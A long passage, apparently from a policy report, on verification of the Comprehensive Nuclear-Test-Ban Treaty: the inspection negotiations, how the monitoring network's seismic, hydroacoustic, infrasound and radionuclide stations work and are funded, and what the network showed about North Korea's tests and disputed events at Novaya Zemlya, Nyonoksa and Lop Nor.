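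The June text leaned toward the American position on intelligence. It allowed information from national technical means that was consistent with "generally recognised principles of international law", a phrase that delegations understood to rule out espionage. China, Pakistan, India and Iran still objected. Ramaker did not risk changing the wording, and in August he read into the record a statement that verification would rest on objective information and respect states' sovereignty. The critics were not fully satisfied but accepted that they were unlikely to get anything better.

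By then the two sides were only a few votes apart on how many of the Council's 51 members had to approve an inspection. A simple majority was 26 and two-thirds was 34. China came down to three-fifths, and the United States, not wanting to lose China's support so late, agreed to 30. China had calculated that this was the smallest number that would stop the United States and its allies from pushing through an inspection regardless of the evidence. The new threshold was the only substantive change to the June text.

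The United States also kept part of its "red light" proposal. Once an inspection has begun, it continues unless a majority of the Council votes to stop it, although drilling requires a separate approval.

Governments also argued about who would sit on the Council, since it would decide on inspections. The five nuclear powers, India, Israel and Pakistan all wanted permanent seats. The negotiators instead agreed to fill a third of each region's seats by considering factors such as a state's nuclear capability, its contributions to the budget and the monitoring stations it hosts. States that thought they might be accused of violations could expect to sit on the Council continuously, and hosting stations would help them do so.

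### Where the contrast holds

The disputes over inspections endangered the treaty more than those over sensors. The United States and China each threatened to walk away over inspections, whereas the arguments about sensors mostly ended in compromises over cost and coverage. According to Medeiros (2001), the American and Chinese positions on inspections and national intelligence were among those that looked irreconcilable in 1994. CISAC's *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a summary of a report by the Chinese negotiator Zou Yunhua, names the possible abuse of inspections as one of only two issues on which China held out to the end. The other was which states had to join before the treaty could enter into force.

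It is less clear that intrusiveness explains the whole difference. Johnson gives three reasons why the sensor talks went well: the same people coordinated them throughout, they broke political disputes into smaller technical ones, and scientists from non-nuclear states took a direct part. They also started from a tested seismic design. The inspection talks had nothing similar, and they left the political questions to the last eight months. (That delay was partly a result of how sensitive the subject was, so the two explanations are hard to separate.)

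Some measures less intrusive than inspections also met strong opposition. Australia and Canada proposed that states share information about their former test sites and declare where they often set off large explosions, but the nuclear powers blocked the idea. China resisted better monitoring of Lop Nor from outside its borders, and it fought longest against the use of national intelligence, much of which a state can gather without entering another country. In these cases governments worried about what others would learn and who would control the information, even when nobody had to visit the site.

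Inspections did not prevent agreement. India blocked the treaty in the Conference on Disarmament in August 1996, mainly because the text did not commit the nuclear powers to disarm and because it made India's ratification a condition for entry into force. The treaty that went to the UN General Assembly included both remote monitoring and on-site inspection.

In June 1995, Austria proposed a clause that could have let both halves of verification start before the treaty entered into force. If the treaty was still not in force two years after the first ratification, the states that had ratified could vote to apply all or part of it provisionally. Inspections might then have become possible among those states. The final treaty has no such clause.

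## Building and running the sensor network without the treaty in force

When the Preparatory Commission's secretariat started work in March 1997, it had the treaty's list of 321 station locations, money from the member states and permission to run the network provisionally. It could not make any government host a station or send data, but governments have since provided most of the worldwide network. To judge what this shows about their attitude to remote monitoring, we need to know what a host gives away by having a station and what it gets in return.

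### What each kind of station picks up

Seismometers measure ground movements far too small to feel. Waves from an underground explosion pass through the Earth and reach other continents within minutes, so monitors rely mainly on seismic stations to find underground tests. The 50 primary stations send data continuously to the data center in Vienna, while the 120 auxiliary stations send data when the center asks for it (CTBTO, 2016). A seismic record alone cannot show whether an explosion was nuclear or chemical.

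The oceans need far fewer stations. Eleven can cover them all because a layer of water about a kilometer below the surface traps sound and carries it for thousands of kilometers, according to EARTH Magazine's *Beyond the bomb*. Six of the stations use hydrophones, or underwater microphones. According to the CTBTO's *Hydroacoustic Supplier Event 2026* (2026), a briefing for companies that might repair or replace this equipment, most of the six have two groups of three hydrophones, set two kilometers apart on moored lines that hold them at least 500 meters above the seabed. A fiber-optic cable carries the data ashore. The other five stations use seismometers on land to detect the vibrations that ocean sound makes when it hits the coast.

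Lawrence points out in *The CTBTO Hydroacoustic Network at 25 years* that the sound reaches the hydrophones with very little noise. Lawrence also writes that the negotiators chose early on to have the network not only tell explosions from other events but also locate them. The stations are good at detecting explosions in or near the water, but of little use for those deep inside a continent.

Infrasound can travel a long way through the atmosphere, so it is most useful for detecting explosions in the air. A deep underground explosion may make very little infrasound. Wind is the main source of interference. The newest station, at an American research base in Antarctica, has sensors at four sites, each with hoses spread over the rocks to average out the gusts. A sound reaches the sites at slightly different times, which shows the direction it came from. Volcanoes, earthquakes and auroras also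 make infrasound, and the Antarctic station has already recorded ice breaking off a glacier, according to the CTBTO's *US nears IMS completion with Antarctic infrasound station*.

Only the radionuclide stations can show that an explosion was nuclear. They draw air through a filter and measure the radiation from the particles it catches. Half are also supposed to measure radioactive xenon. Xenon is a noble gas that hardly reacts with anything, so it can seep out of an underground cavity that traps solid particles. Specialized laboratories can analyze samples in more detail.

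Xenon monitoring fails if no gas leaks out, or if the wind carries it away from every detector. Nuclear reactors and medical isotope factories also release radioactive xenon, and the CTBTO describes this background as highly variable. It runs three movable xenon detectors in Japan to learn what levels are normal. A detection may also come days after the event, and analysts need weather models to work out where the air came from.

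Each technology therefore has large gaps when used alone. Lawrence argues that combining them makes cheating harder, because a cheat has to account for all four at once. For example, a test held deep underground to contain the radioactivity will still shake the ground.

### From a seismometer in Côte d'Ivoire to a bulletin

Dimbokro, a town in Côte d'Ivoire, has a primary seismic station and an infrasound station. If waves from a distant underground explosion reach the seismometer there, it turns the ground's movement into an electrical signal, and a digitizer turns the signal into numbers. A computer at the station adds the time and a digital signature that lets the data center check that nobody has altered the data on the way.

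The data then reach Vienna almost immediately over a closed network of satellite, mobile, internet and land connections that covers more than 100 countries and territories. In 2025, the network carried an average of 36 gigabytes of data and analysis a day.

At the International Data Centre, software looks for signals that stand out from background noise. It measures when each one arrived, how strong it was and roughly where it came from. One station's data can't locate the source precisely, so the software searches detections from the whole network for groups that a single event could have caused. If the arrival times at a dozen stations fit one place and one moment, it lists a probable event there. The center can then request recordings from auxiliary stations to improve the estimate.

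Grouping the signals correctly is hard, as the scientists had found in their 1991 trial. If the software puts the wrong signals together, it can list an event that never happened or miss a real one. Human analysts therefore go through the automatic list, correct the measurements, delete false events and add missing ones. The result is the Reviewed Event Bulletin, the center's main list of events.

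In 2025 the member states agreed to replace the program that prepares the list for the analysts with NET-VISA, which uses machine learning and Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian program starts with expectations, known as priors, and updates them with new evidence. NET-VISA's priors include how often events happen in each part of the world and how likely each station is to detect them. The program then searches for the set of events that best explains what the stations recorded, and it can account for a station's failure to detect an event it should have detected.

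The decision went through Working Group B, the Commission's committee on verification. Its experts on seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound data reviewed six presentations about the change and proposed going ahead with long-term priors. The working group accepted the proposal at its session in August and September 2025. Analysts will still decide what goes into the Reviewed Event Bulletin, and they should have fewer mistakes to correct. Authorized users in the member states will also be able to get NET-VISA's own unedited bulletin.

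Governments also supply some of the software. The United States donated a new interface for analysts, and experts from 25 countries' data centers tested it until July 2025. France helps to develop the infrasound software. Norway provided an updated display for threshold monitoring, which estimates the largest event that the network could have missed. A member that distrusts a donated program can test it or analyze the raw data with its own tools.

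The center sends its bulletins to governments over the same communications network and through a secure website. If an explosion leaked xenon, a radionuclide station might report it some days later, and weather models would help show whether the gas could have come from the explosion site. Governments will also be able to ask for a closer technical analysis of an event. The center is preparing software for this that compares new recordings with those of earlier events, since two explosions at the same site usually produce similar waves.

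Officially, the data center is still in provisional mode. Its plan for entering full service has seven phases, and in 2025 the Commission was still drafting the acceptance tests for the sixth.

### Who owns a station

Host states own the stations, but the treaty puts them under the authority of the permanent organization. Until that organization exists, the Commission seeks a separate facility agreement with each host. According to the CTBTO's *Facility Agreements*, the host promises to run and maintain the station, supply it with utilities and send its data to Vienna, even before the treaty enters into force. The agreement also covers the station's physical security and technical visits by the Commission's staff. The Commission gets privileges and immunities in the host country, including exemption from taxes and customs duties.

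Facility agreements also allow work on the ground. The French agreement of 2001 allowed the secretariat to make an inventory of existing facilities, survey sites, and upgrade and certify stations (CTBTO, *France signs facility agreement*). Senegal's agreement, which the CTBTO's *Senegal* announcement calls the seventeenth of its kind, gave the Commission legal authority to work on a seismic station at Mbour. When the Commission pays for a new station, the agreement can also settle how the host comes to own it. The CTBTO's *Facility agreement with Ecuador concluded* mentions this, along with arrangements for local operators and help with importing spare parts.

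By the end of 2025, 50 of the 89 host states had signed an agreement, and 42 agreements were in force. Côte d'Ivoire signed one in March 2026 for its two stations in Dimbokro (CTBTO, 2026). Some agreements have stalled after signature. Cameroon and Cabo Verde signed theirs in November 2006, but neither is in force twenty years later.

The 42 states with facility agreements in force host around 55 percent of the planned facilities. About 39 percent are in countries that have not signed one, including Germany, Japan and the United States, which has more facilities than any other country. Countries can evidently host working stations without a facility agreement. The Commission also relies on contracts for testing, running and maintaining stations, and at the end of 2025 these covered 151 stations and 14 laboratories.

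The lack of an agreement still causes practical problems, especially at borders. In 2025 the Commission delivered 350 shipments of equipment to 63 host countries. It wants faster customs clearance because a delayed part can keep a station offline, and it says that agreements make repairs quicker and cheaper.

### How much of the network exists

By the end of 2025, the Commission had certified 293 of the 321 stations and 14 of the 16 laboratories. A certified station has met the network's technical requirements, but it may not deliver all its data. The last column of the table shows the average share of data that certified stations made available in 2024.

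| Part of the network | Planned | Certified, end of 2025 | Data available, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic stations | 50 | 45 | 87.8% |
| Auxiliary seismic stations | 120 | 110 | 84.1% |
| Hydroacoustic stations | 11 | 11 | 84.5% |
| Infrasound stations | 60 | 54 | 97.5% |
| Radionuclide stations (particles) | 80 | 73 | 95.5% |
| Noble gas systems at radionuclide stations | 40 | 26 | 87.3% |
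| Laboratories | 16 | 14 | Not applicable |

Of the 28 uncertified stations, eight were in place, two were under construction and five were in contract negotiations. Work on the other 13 had not started. The noble gas systems were the furthest behind. Thirty-two were in place, but only 26 were certified, and only five laboratories were certified to analyze noble gases.

The infrasound station at Palmer Station, Antarctica, was certified on 5 October 2026, bringing the number of certified stations to at least 294. It also completed the network's American part, which has 39 facilities. The University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* (2026) reports that a cargo ship brought about eight tons of instruments and supplies, while the engineers crossed the Drake Passage in a 77-foot sailboat. They had 20 days to build the station and carried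 much of the equipment over the rocks by hand. Because fuel is hard to deliver there, the station runs on solar panels and batteries and uses half as much power as other stations. Negotiators had fixed its coordinates nearly three decades earlier.

According to the university, the network requires at least 98 percent uptime from each station. None of the averages for 2024 reached that level, although infrasound came close. The number of certified stations can also be misleading. The hydroacoustic network has been complete since 2017, and all 11 of its stations are certified, but for years only half of one station was working. The cable to the northern hydrophones at Diego Garcia, in the Indian Ocean, broke in March 2014. The Commission did not repair it until July 2026, which gave the network full coverage for the first time, according to the CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired* (2026).

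Losing a station matters more in the oceans because there are so few. The CTBTO's *Welcome back HA03*, about a station rebuilt on Robinson Crusoe Island in the South Pacific, notes that the hydroacoustic network has little redundancy. The rebuilt station started sending data again in the same month the Diego Garcia cable broke.

### Money and old equipment

The Commission's 2025 budget was $139.3 million, counting one euro as one dollar because members pay in both currencies. At the July 2025 exchange rate, it was closer to $149 million. The members froze the total for 2026, so the same nominal budget has to cover higher prices.

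They have also been slower to pay. By the end of 2025 the Commission had collected 84.3 percent of that year's dues in dollars and 83.5 percent of those in euros, down from 95.4 and 93.4 percent a year earlier. Only 104 of the 187 members had paid in full. If the dues matched the budget, the missing money came to roughly $22 million, more than a seventh of the Commission's planned spending. In August 2026 the European Union told the other members it was concerned about the frozen budget and asked those in arrears to pay without further delay (The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026)).

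From 1997 to 2025 the Commission's budgets came to about $3.1 billion, according to the CTBTO. Around 80 percent went to verification, including $558 million for installing and upgrading stations. Much of the equipment is now old. The hydrophone stations have a median age of 20 years, and the oldest is 26. The secretariat has put off many replacements by making equipment last longer than planned, but it warned in its report for 2025 that it could not keep doing so.

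The Commission gives priority to parts that often fail or whose failure would shut a station down for a long time. The CTBTO (2024) lists other reasons for renewing infrasound equipment, such as noisy data or a station no longer meeting calibration rules. During 2025 the Commission worked on 62 replacement projects and finished 13. More than 130 stations needed maintenance or technical support that year, some of it remote. In 18 cases the secretariat had to buy parts urgently because a station had failed or was about to.

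Repairs at sea are the most difficult. Most of the hydrophone cables reach depths of up to 2,500 meters, and one reaches about 5,200. To repair the cable at Diego Garcia, the Commission had to test the onshore equipment, order a new section and find a suitable ship. It is now developing a modular design that would let a repair crew disconnect a damaged part without disturbing the rest.

Members gave up $12.4 million of a surplus from 2022 and 2023 that they could have taken back, and $9.9 million of that went to keeping the stations running. Since 2023 they have also been discussing a long-term plan for replacing equipment, which would need updating every six years.

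Auxiliary seismic stations also have a funding problem. The treaty makes the host country pay to run them, and the Commission's regular budget covers only authenticating the data and sending them to Vienna. This is hard for developing countries whose station does not belong to a larger national network. Germany, Italy, Kazakhstan and the European Union have helped pay for repairs. In 2025 two stations in Indonesia and one in Kazakhstan started working again, and the Commission took steps to stabilize others in Bangladesh, Senegal and Sri Lanka.

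Auxiliary stations had the lowest data availability of any group in 2024, which fits the idea that unpaid hosting is less reliable. But the difference is small, and availability was almost as low at the hydroacoustic stations, even though the Commission pays for their upkeep. Geography and equipment type also matter.

### What governments get in return

Every signatory has the right to the data and the center's analysis, even if it hosts no station and has not ratified the treaty. About 2,000 authorized users in 153 countries had access in 2025. A small country can therefore look at the same recordings of a suspicious event as the United States, instead of relying on what American intelligence agencies choose to share.

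Signatories have equal rights to the data but have not used it equally. The other 34 signatories had no access, and some of those with access made little use of it. The data can hardly have been these states' main reason for joining. In 2022 the secretariat started a program to help every signatory set up a national data center, the office that receives and studies the data. By the end of 2025 it had helped establish or revive 17 centers and given computer equipment to 19 states.

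The Commission also trains station operators and staff of national data centers, more than 12,700 of whom have taken part in its courses since 1999. In 2025 it held some courses and workshops in French, Spanish and Russian. Engineers who visit a station are supposed to train the local operators. The Commission also gives national centers free software for analyzing the data.

Host countries also get the equipment. The Commission generally pays to run and maintain the facilities it has certified, except for auxiliary stations. A country can therefore own a modern seismic station, with trained staff, that it might not have bought for itself. The facility may also attract scientific work, as some governments had hoped during the negotiations.

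The most practical civil use is tsunami warning. Large undersea earthquakes show up quickly in the seismic and hydroacoustic data, which the Commission can send directly to the warning centers of countries that have signed an agreement with it. Cuba and Peru became the 21st and 22nd countries to sign one in 2025. Scientists also use the data to study marine life, the environment and climate change. At the end of 2025, the Commission had 28 active contracts giving researchers free access to selected data.

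These benefits gave science ministries, weather services and disaster agencies their own reasons to keep a station running, whatever their governments thought about nuclear tests. Hosting a station is therefore weak evidence that a state is willing to be monitored, and the available figures cannot show which states would have refused without the benefits.

### What a host lets in

A monitoring station stays in one place known to other governments, and the host's own institutions usually run it. It cannot be used to follow up a suspicion by looking inside a nearby building. Much of what it records comes from far away, often from abroad, so a host government mainly helps to monitor other countries. Refusing to host a station would not hide a government's own tests from stations abroad, though it might make small tests harder to detect.

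Stations collect some information about the host that is unrelated to nuclear testing. A seismometer records mine blasts and earthquakes, and a radionuclide station may pick up routine releases from the host's reactors. All signatories, including the host's rivals, can see the data. The data reveal much less than a visit to a military site would, but the exposure is still a drawback, particularly for a country that is secretive about its nuclear industry.

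Foreigners also visit the stations. Before a station opens, outside experts may survey the site and check the equipment. In 2025, 18 stations in 14 countries, including two in China, had maintenance and repair visits, and manufacturers sent their own technicians to others. A Commission engineer worked with the American team in Antarctica throughout the installation. The Commission and the local operators also increasingly use the communications network to check and control stations remotely.

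A government that hosts a station has already accepted international staff and equipment on its territory. But the staff come to an agreed place to maintain known equipment, and the host can prepare for their visits. How it treats them is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat inspectors searching for a violation.

The two operations also differ in size. At the end of 2025 the secretariat had 181 staff in the divisions that run the sensors and the data center, and 33 in the division that prepares inspections. This is partly because only the sensors need daily attention so far.

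Because the treaty is not in force, it does not yet oblige any host to send data. Hosts with a facility agreement in force have a separate legal obligation to do so. Elsewhere, transmission depends on contracts, habit and the government's continued willingness to cooperate. Even a facility agreement does not guarantee data. Russia's has been in force since 2006, but several Russian stations temporarily stopped transmitting in August 2019.

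Cooperation can also lapse without anyone deciding to end it. A host may run out of money for an auxiliary station, leave a spare part in customs or fail to replace a trained operator. Other members can weaken the network by paying their dues late. If the treaty entered into force, it would oblige hosts to supply data, but they would still have to pay for the upkeep of their auxiliary stations.

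## What the sensors established and what they could not

The monitoring network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017. Each was strong enough to register on other continents. The network had less evidence about the three disputed events. Two were small tremors in the regions of the Russian and Chinese test sites. The third was an accident in northern Russia, after which several Russian stations stopped sending data.

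### Six tests in North Korea

The table gives the data center's magnitudes and the yields that Yao and colleagues estimated in 2018, as reproduced on the website *North Korea Nuclear Tests*. The magnitude scale is logarithmic, so waves from a magnitude 5 event are ten times as large as those from a magnitude 4 event.

| Date | Magnitude | Estimated yield (kilotons) | Radioactive xenon linked to the test |
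|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | 0.5 | Yes, in Canada about two weeks later |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | 7.7 ± 2.0 | None |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | 13.5 ± 4.1 | Yes, in Japan and Russia, from about 55 days later |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.8 | 11.4 ± 4.4 | None confirmed |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | 18.0 ± 5.9 | None confirmed |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | 109.4 ± 48.6 | None confirmed |

Scoop's *Initial Findings On The DPRK’s Announced Test* (2009), a reprinted CTBTO release, gives the first two magnitudes. The last magnitude was 5.8 in the automatic analysis, which used data from 36 seismic stations. CTBTO (2017) reports that the center then raised it to 6.1.

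About 20 seismic stations detected North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, when much of the monitoring network had not been built. In 2009, with three-quarters of the network running, the CTBTO counted more than 60. In 2013, 94 seismic and two infrasound stations detected a test, and governments had the data before North Korea announced it. E-International Relations gives only 27 stations for the January 2016 test, probably from an early bulletin, since that explosion was about as strong as the one in 2013. More than 100 facilities recorded the 2017 test.

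The location estimates also became more precise. CTBTO (2013) placed the first explosion within an area of 880 square kilometers, the second within 265 and the third within 181. The treaty lets inspectors search up to 1,000 square kilometers, so all three areas were within the limit.

Seismologists outside the network could check the results. The University of Vienna (2017) recorded the last two tests, in 2016 and 2017, at temporary stations in Austria and Slovakia, about 8,000 kilometers away. The waves had nearly the same shape, but those from 2017 were nine times larger. From its own recordings, NORSAR (2017) estimated the last test at 120 kilotons, eight times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

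Seismic waves could not show that these explosions were nuclear, because a large chemical charge pushes on the surrounding rock in much the same way. In 1993 the United States set off more than 1,000 tons of chemical explosive in a Nevada tunnel to compare the seismic waves from chemical and nuclear explosions. Radioactive xenon linked to a test would prove that a nuclear reaction had taken place, but the network found such xenon only in 2006 and 2013.

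The CTBTO nearly missed the radioactive gas from North Korea's February 2013 test. A month after the explosion, it had still found none. Its station at Takasaki, Japan, detected xenon about 55 days after the test, when less than a thousandth of the original xenon-133 was left. The station at Ussuriysk, Russia, then detected it too. The stations also found a second form of xenon that decays more slowly. Analysts used the ratio between the two to calculate a rough date for the nuclear reaction, which was consistent with the February test.

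For the other four tests, governments had to rely on the seismic data, the location and North Korea's own announcements. That was enough for the 2017 test, because nobody could plausibly have put 100,000 tons of chemical explosive inside a mountain. A government could conceivably fake a test as small as the first one with chemical explosives, so the xenon found in Canada was more important for confirming that test.

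### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Analysts first look at an event's location and depth. Nobody can dig a test shaft 15 kilometers down, so an event at that depth must be natural. But the depth of a shallow event is hard to measure. Two tremors shook the North Korean test site on 23 September 2017. The US Geological Survey measured one at magnitude 3.5, but it had to assume a depth of five kilometers and could not say whether the tremor was natural. The head of the CTBTO, Lassina Zerbo, thought both were unlikely to be man-made, according to Fortune (2017).

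The shape of the signal helps more. An explosion squeezes the surrounding rock in every direction, so it produces mainly compressional waves, which move the ground back and forth along the wave's path. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other and also produce strong shear waves, which move the ground from side to side. Shear waves travel more slowly and arrive later, so analysts can measure them separately. The Vienna seismologists took the absence of shear waves in 2017 as further evidence of an explosion.

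Analysts can also compare surface waves with waves that travel through the Earth's interior, as seismologists learned to do after the first test ban talks failed. This works well for larger events, but surface waves from a small event may be too weak to measure at a distant station. For small events, analysts instead compare compressional and shear waves at stations within perhaps a thousand kilometers. This comparison is harder because explosions can also produce some shear waves, and earthquakes send weaker shear waves in some directions than in others. Readings from several directions reduce the risk of a mistake.

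Analysts can also compare a new event with older ones from the same area. On 27 February 2022, a magnitude 4.8 event occurred near China's Lop Nor test site. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) found that the event's waves looked more like those of earlier earthquakes in the region than those of past nuclear tests. The tremor that the United States now calls a Chinese nuclear test had a magnitude of only about 2.75, so its waves were roughly a hundred times weaker than those of the 2022 event.

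### From magnitude to yield

For an explosion in close contact with hard rock, seismologists often use a formula calibrated at the main Soviet test site, which agrees with the figures from Richards and Zavales for the 1991 trial:

*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*

Here *m* is the magnitude and *Y* is the yield in kilotons. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so one kiloton gives a magnitude of 4.45. For 500 tons, *Y* is 0.5 and its logarithm is about −0.3, so the magnitude is about 4.2.

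A tester can weaken the seismic waves from an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, where the hot gas expands before it reaches the walls and so pushes on them more gently. Seismologists call this decoupling. According to a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, summarized by Liang (2026) in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, the greatest reduction on record was a factor of 70, in a salt dome, and the expected reduction in other rock was a factor of 20 to 40. To estimate the magnitude of a decoupled test, we divide the yield by this factor before using the formula.

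| Explosion | Apparent yield | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton, not muffled | 1,000 tons | 4.45 |
| 500 tons, not muffled | 500 tons | 4.2 |
| 1 kiloton in a cavity in hard rock, factor 20 | 50 tons | 3.5 |
| 1 kiloton in a cavity in hard rock, factor 40 | 25 tons | 3.2 |
| 1 kiloton in a cavity in salt, factor 70 | 14 tons | 3.1 |

These figures are rough. The formula gives about 1.2 kilotons for North Korea's 2009 test, whereas Yao and colleagues estimated 7.7. For the 2017 test it gives almost 160 kilotons, at the top of their range. Magnitude also depends on the type of rock and on depth, because a deeper explosion generally produces weaker waves. A yield calculated from magnitude alone can therefore be wrong by a factor of several.

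### What the threshold means

In February 2026 the CTBTO's executive secretary, Robert Floyd, said the network could identify events consistent with nuclear explosions of about 500 tons or more (CTBTO, 2026). The negotiators had designed it for one kiloton. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German foreign policy institute SWP, gives a slightly more cautious threshold of 500 to 1,000 tons for reliable detection. Both figures are for unmuffled explosions. If a hard-rock cavity reduced the signal by a factor of 20, a ten-kiloton explosion would look like one of 500 tons.

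The threshold also varies by region. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, examined the center's reviewed bulletins for a wide area around Lop Nor. The bulletins list more than 5,000 events since 2003 and seem to be complete down to about magnitude 4.0, which the formula converts to about 250 tons. They also list many weaker events, but omit a larger share of them as the magnitude falls.

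At a known test site, analysts can search new data for signals that match recordings of past explosions. Liang cites a 2020 report by Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin, who thought this method might detect a new underground explosion of a few tons or less. But detecting a weak signal is easier than showing what caused it, and Floyd's figure of 500 tons is the level at which the network can do more than detect an event.

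Muffling has drawbacks for the tester. Kitov estimates that hiding about one kiloton requires a cavity some 20 meters in radius. For a sphere, that means removing about 33,500 cubic meters of rock without satellites detecting the work. Tunnels and other long cavities are easier to dig, but they have reduced the signal from chemical explosions by a factor of only five to ten. Gas could still escape through cracks and reach a radionuclide station. The National Academies also stressed that the tester can't be sure in advance how well the cavity will work.

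These difficulties would probably deter a country with no testing experience. According to Goreses, Floyd told reporters in 2026 that if any state tested its way to a first weapon, "it will be known to all." An established nuclear power could gain something from much smaller tests. The National Academies thought explosions under 100 tons could help with safety tests and simple low-yield designs, and explosions between 100 tons and a kiloton could help with better implosion designs. The network is therefore better at catching a new nuclear power than at catching an established one refining its weapons.

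### Novaya Zemlya, 1997

On 16 August 1997 seismic stations recorded a tremor of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its test site. American intelligence agencies had noticed activity at the site around the same time, and officials suspected a small nuclear explosion. Russia denied this and said the tremor was an earthquake.

Better seismic data soon showed that the tremor had happened under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometers from the test site. Paul Richards and Won-Young Kim of Columbia University wrote in *Nature* that October that the waves looked like those of an earthquake, not like those of a known nuclear test at Novaya Zemlya. A weaker tremor about four hours later was also consistent with an earthquake and its aftershock. In November the CIA, which had asked a panel of outside experts to investigate, said that the tremor was not nuclear and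 was unrelated to the activity at the site.

Remote data resolved this dispute, though it took more than two months, and the prototype network at the time was much smaller than today's. An explosion of magnitude 3.5 would have had a yield of only about 50 tons by the hard-rock formula. The location was decisive because a secret test under the Kara Sea would have been very hard to arrange.

If the treaty had been in force, the United States could have put its question to Russia formally, and Russia would have had 48 hours to answer. An inspection would probably have added little. The treaty limits an inspection area to 50 kilometers across, so inspectors could not have searched both the test site and the location of the tremor. A visit to the test site might have explained the activity there, but there was no longer any seismic evidence for choosing that location.

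### Nyonoksa, 2019

The accident of 8 August 2019 posed a different problem, because everyone agreed that an explosion had taken place. It happened at a Russian naval test range near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, and killed five employees of Rosatom, the state nuclear company. The network's seismic and infrasound stations recorded the explosion. Rosatom said its staff had been working on an isotope power source for a liquid-fueled engine. The Russian weather service later reported short-lived isotopes of strontium, barium and lanthanum in the nearby city of Severodvinsk, which many outside experts took as a sign that a reactor had been involved. That October an American official, Thomas DiNanno, told a UN committee that a nuclear reaction had occurred while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile.

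Two days after the explosion, the radionuclide stations at Dubna and Kirov stopped sending data to Vienna. Stations at Bilibino and Zalesovo stopped on 13 August. The CTBTO said the operators had reported communication and network problems. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said sending the data was voluntary. About a week after they stopped, Bilibino and Zalesovo were sending data again, including readings they had stored in the meantime.

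Four stations failing within a few days looks suspicious, but it does not prove that the Russian government ordered them to stop. Such an order could not have hidden the explosion, which stations had already recorded, or kept radioactive particles from drifting to detectors in other countries. But the failures did deprive governments of readings from stations in Russia while the particles might still have been passing over.

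Inspectors in the area could have looked for the isotopes and perhaps established whether a reactor was involved. But no government seriously accused Russia of testing a nuclear weapon, and the treaty allows inspections only to clarify whether a nuclear explosion violated the ban. An accidental chain reaction in a missile engine probably would not qualify. Other governments would have had to justify sending inspectors to a secret missile range over something the treaty might not cover.

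Having the treaty in force would have mattered more for the data. Russia would have been obliged to supply them, and the other parties could have asked about the interruption through the Executive Council. Ryabkov could not then have called transmission voluntary. But Russia had already promised in its facility agreement to send data, so a treaty duty would have given it more reason not to interrupt them deliberately but could not have prevented it from doing so.

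### Lop Nor, 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, by then the State Department's undersecretary for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had conducted a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020. According to Liang, this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory. DiNanno also said that China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons and had used decoupling to hide its explosions.

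On 11 February a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. President Trump had said in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries.

Floyd responded on the day of DiNanno's speech. In a statement quoted in JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), he said that the network had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test explosion on the date of the alleged test, and that later analysis had not changed this finding.

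On 17 February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, added a time, 9:18 GMT, and a magnitude of 2.75. Floyd then said that the network had detected two very small seismic events at that time, 12 seconds apart, and that they were too far below the 500-ton level for anyone to determine their cause with confidence from these data alone. The two statements are compatible, because a station can record a tremor in which the data center finds no sign of a nuclear test.

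A station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, more than 450 miles from Lop Nor, recorded the signal. It is probably the station that negotiators agreed in 1996 to move closer to the Chinese border. Without that bargain, the tremors might have gone unnoticed.

Norwegian seismologists at NORSAR also found a signal. Its compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, which can be a sign of an explosion. But NORSAR warned that natural earthquakes can look the same, especially with only one good station, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. Ben Dando, a seismologist there, told NPR that the signal was weak (Connecticut Public (2026)).

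#### How far the evidence goes

Estimates of the yield depend mostly on assumptions. The formula for hard rock converts magnitude 2.75 to about five tons for an unmuffled explosion. SWP gives the State Department's figure as ten tons and multiplies it by 20 to 40 to get 200 to 400 tons for an explosion muffled by a cavity. SWP then argues that such a yield would be unusually high for the permitted kinds of experiment, which suggests a nuclear explosion. This argument is partly circular, because the yield is high only if someone muffled an explosion, and the signal alone does not show that there was an explosion.

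SWP also treats the 12-second gap as a sign of a muffled explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity. Collapses do follow some underground tests, and in North Korea in 2017 one came about eight and a half minutes after the explosion. But Law in Action's *Can it Be An Earthquake* notes that two small earthquakes can also happen close together.

The locations are another problem for this reading. SWP puts the event beneath the test site, but JIIA points out that both positions Floyd gave are well over 100 kilometers away. The two positions are also about 59 kilometers apart, calculated from the coordinates, whereas an explosion and the collapse it caused should be in the same place. The most likely reason is that analysts could not locate such weak signals accurately. The coordinates therefore neither rule out the test site nor support placing the event there.

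Kitov reprocessed the network's data for 21 to 23 June with a method that looks for signals like those of known events in the area. It produced 30 possible events, 12 of them on 22 June, and human analysts would still have to review all 30. Twenty fell between 6:00 and 15:00 GMT, and most came from places with a history of activity. Kitov took this as a hint that most came from open-pit mines and other industry. The alleged test, at 9:18, falls within the same hours, but a weapons laboratory might also prefer to work during the day. Kitov had only the date from news reports, not the time, and did not match any of the 30 events to the American claim.

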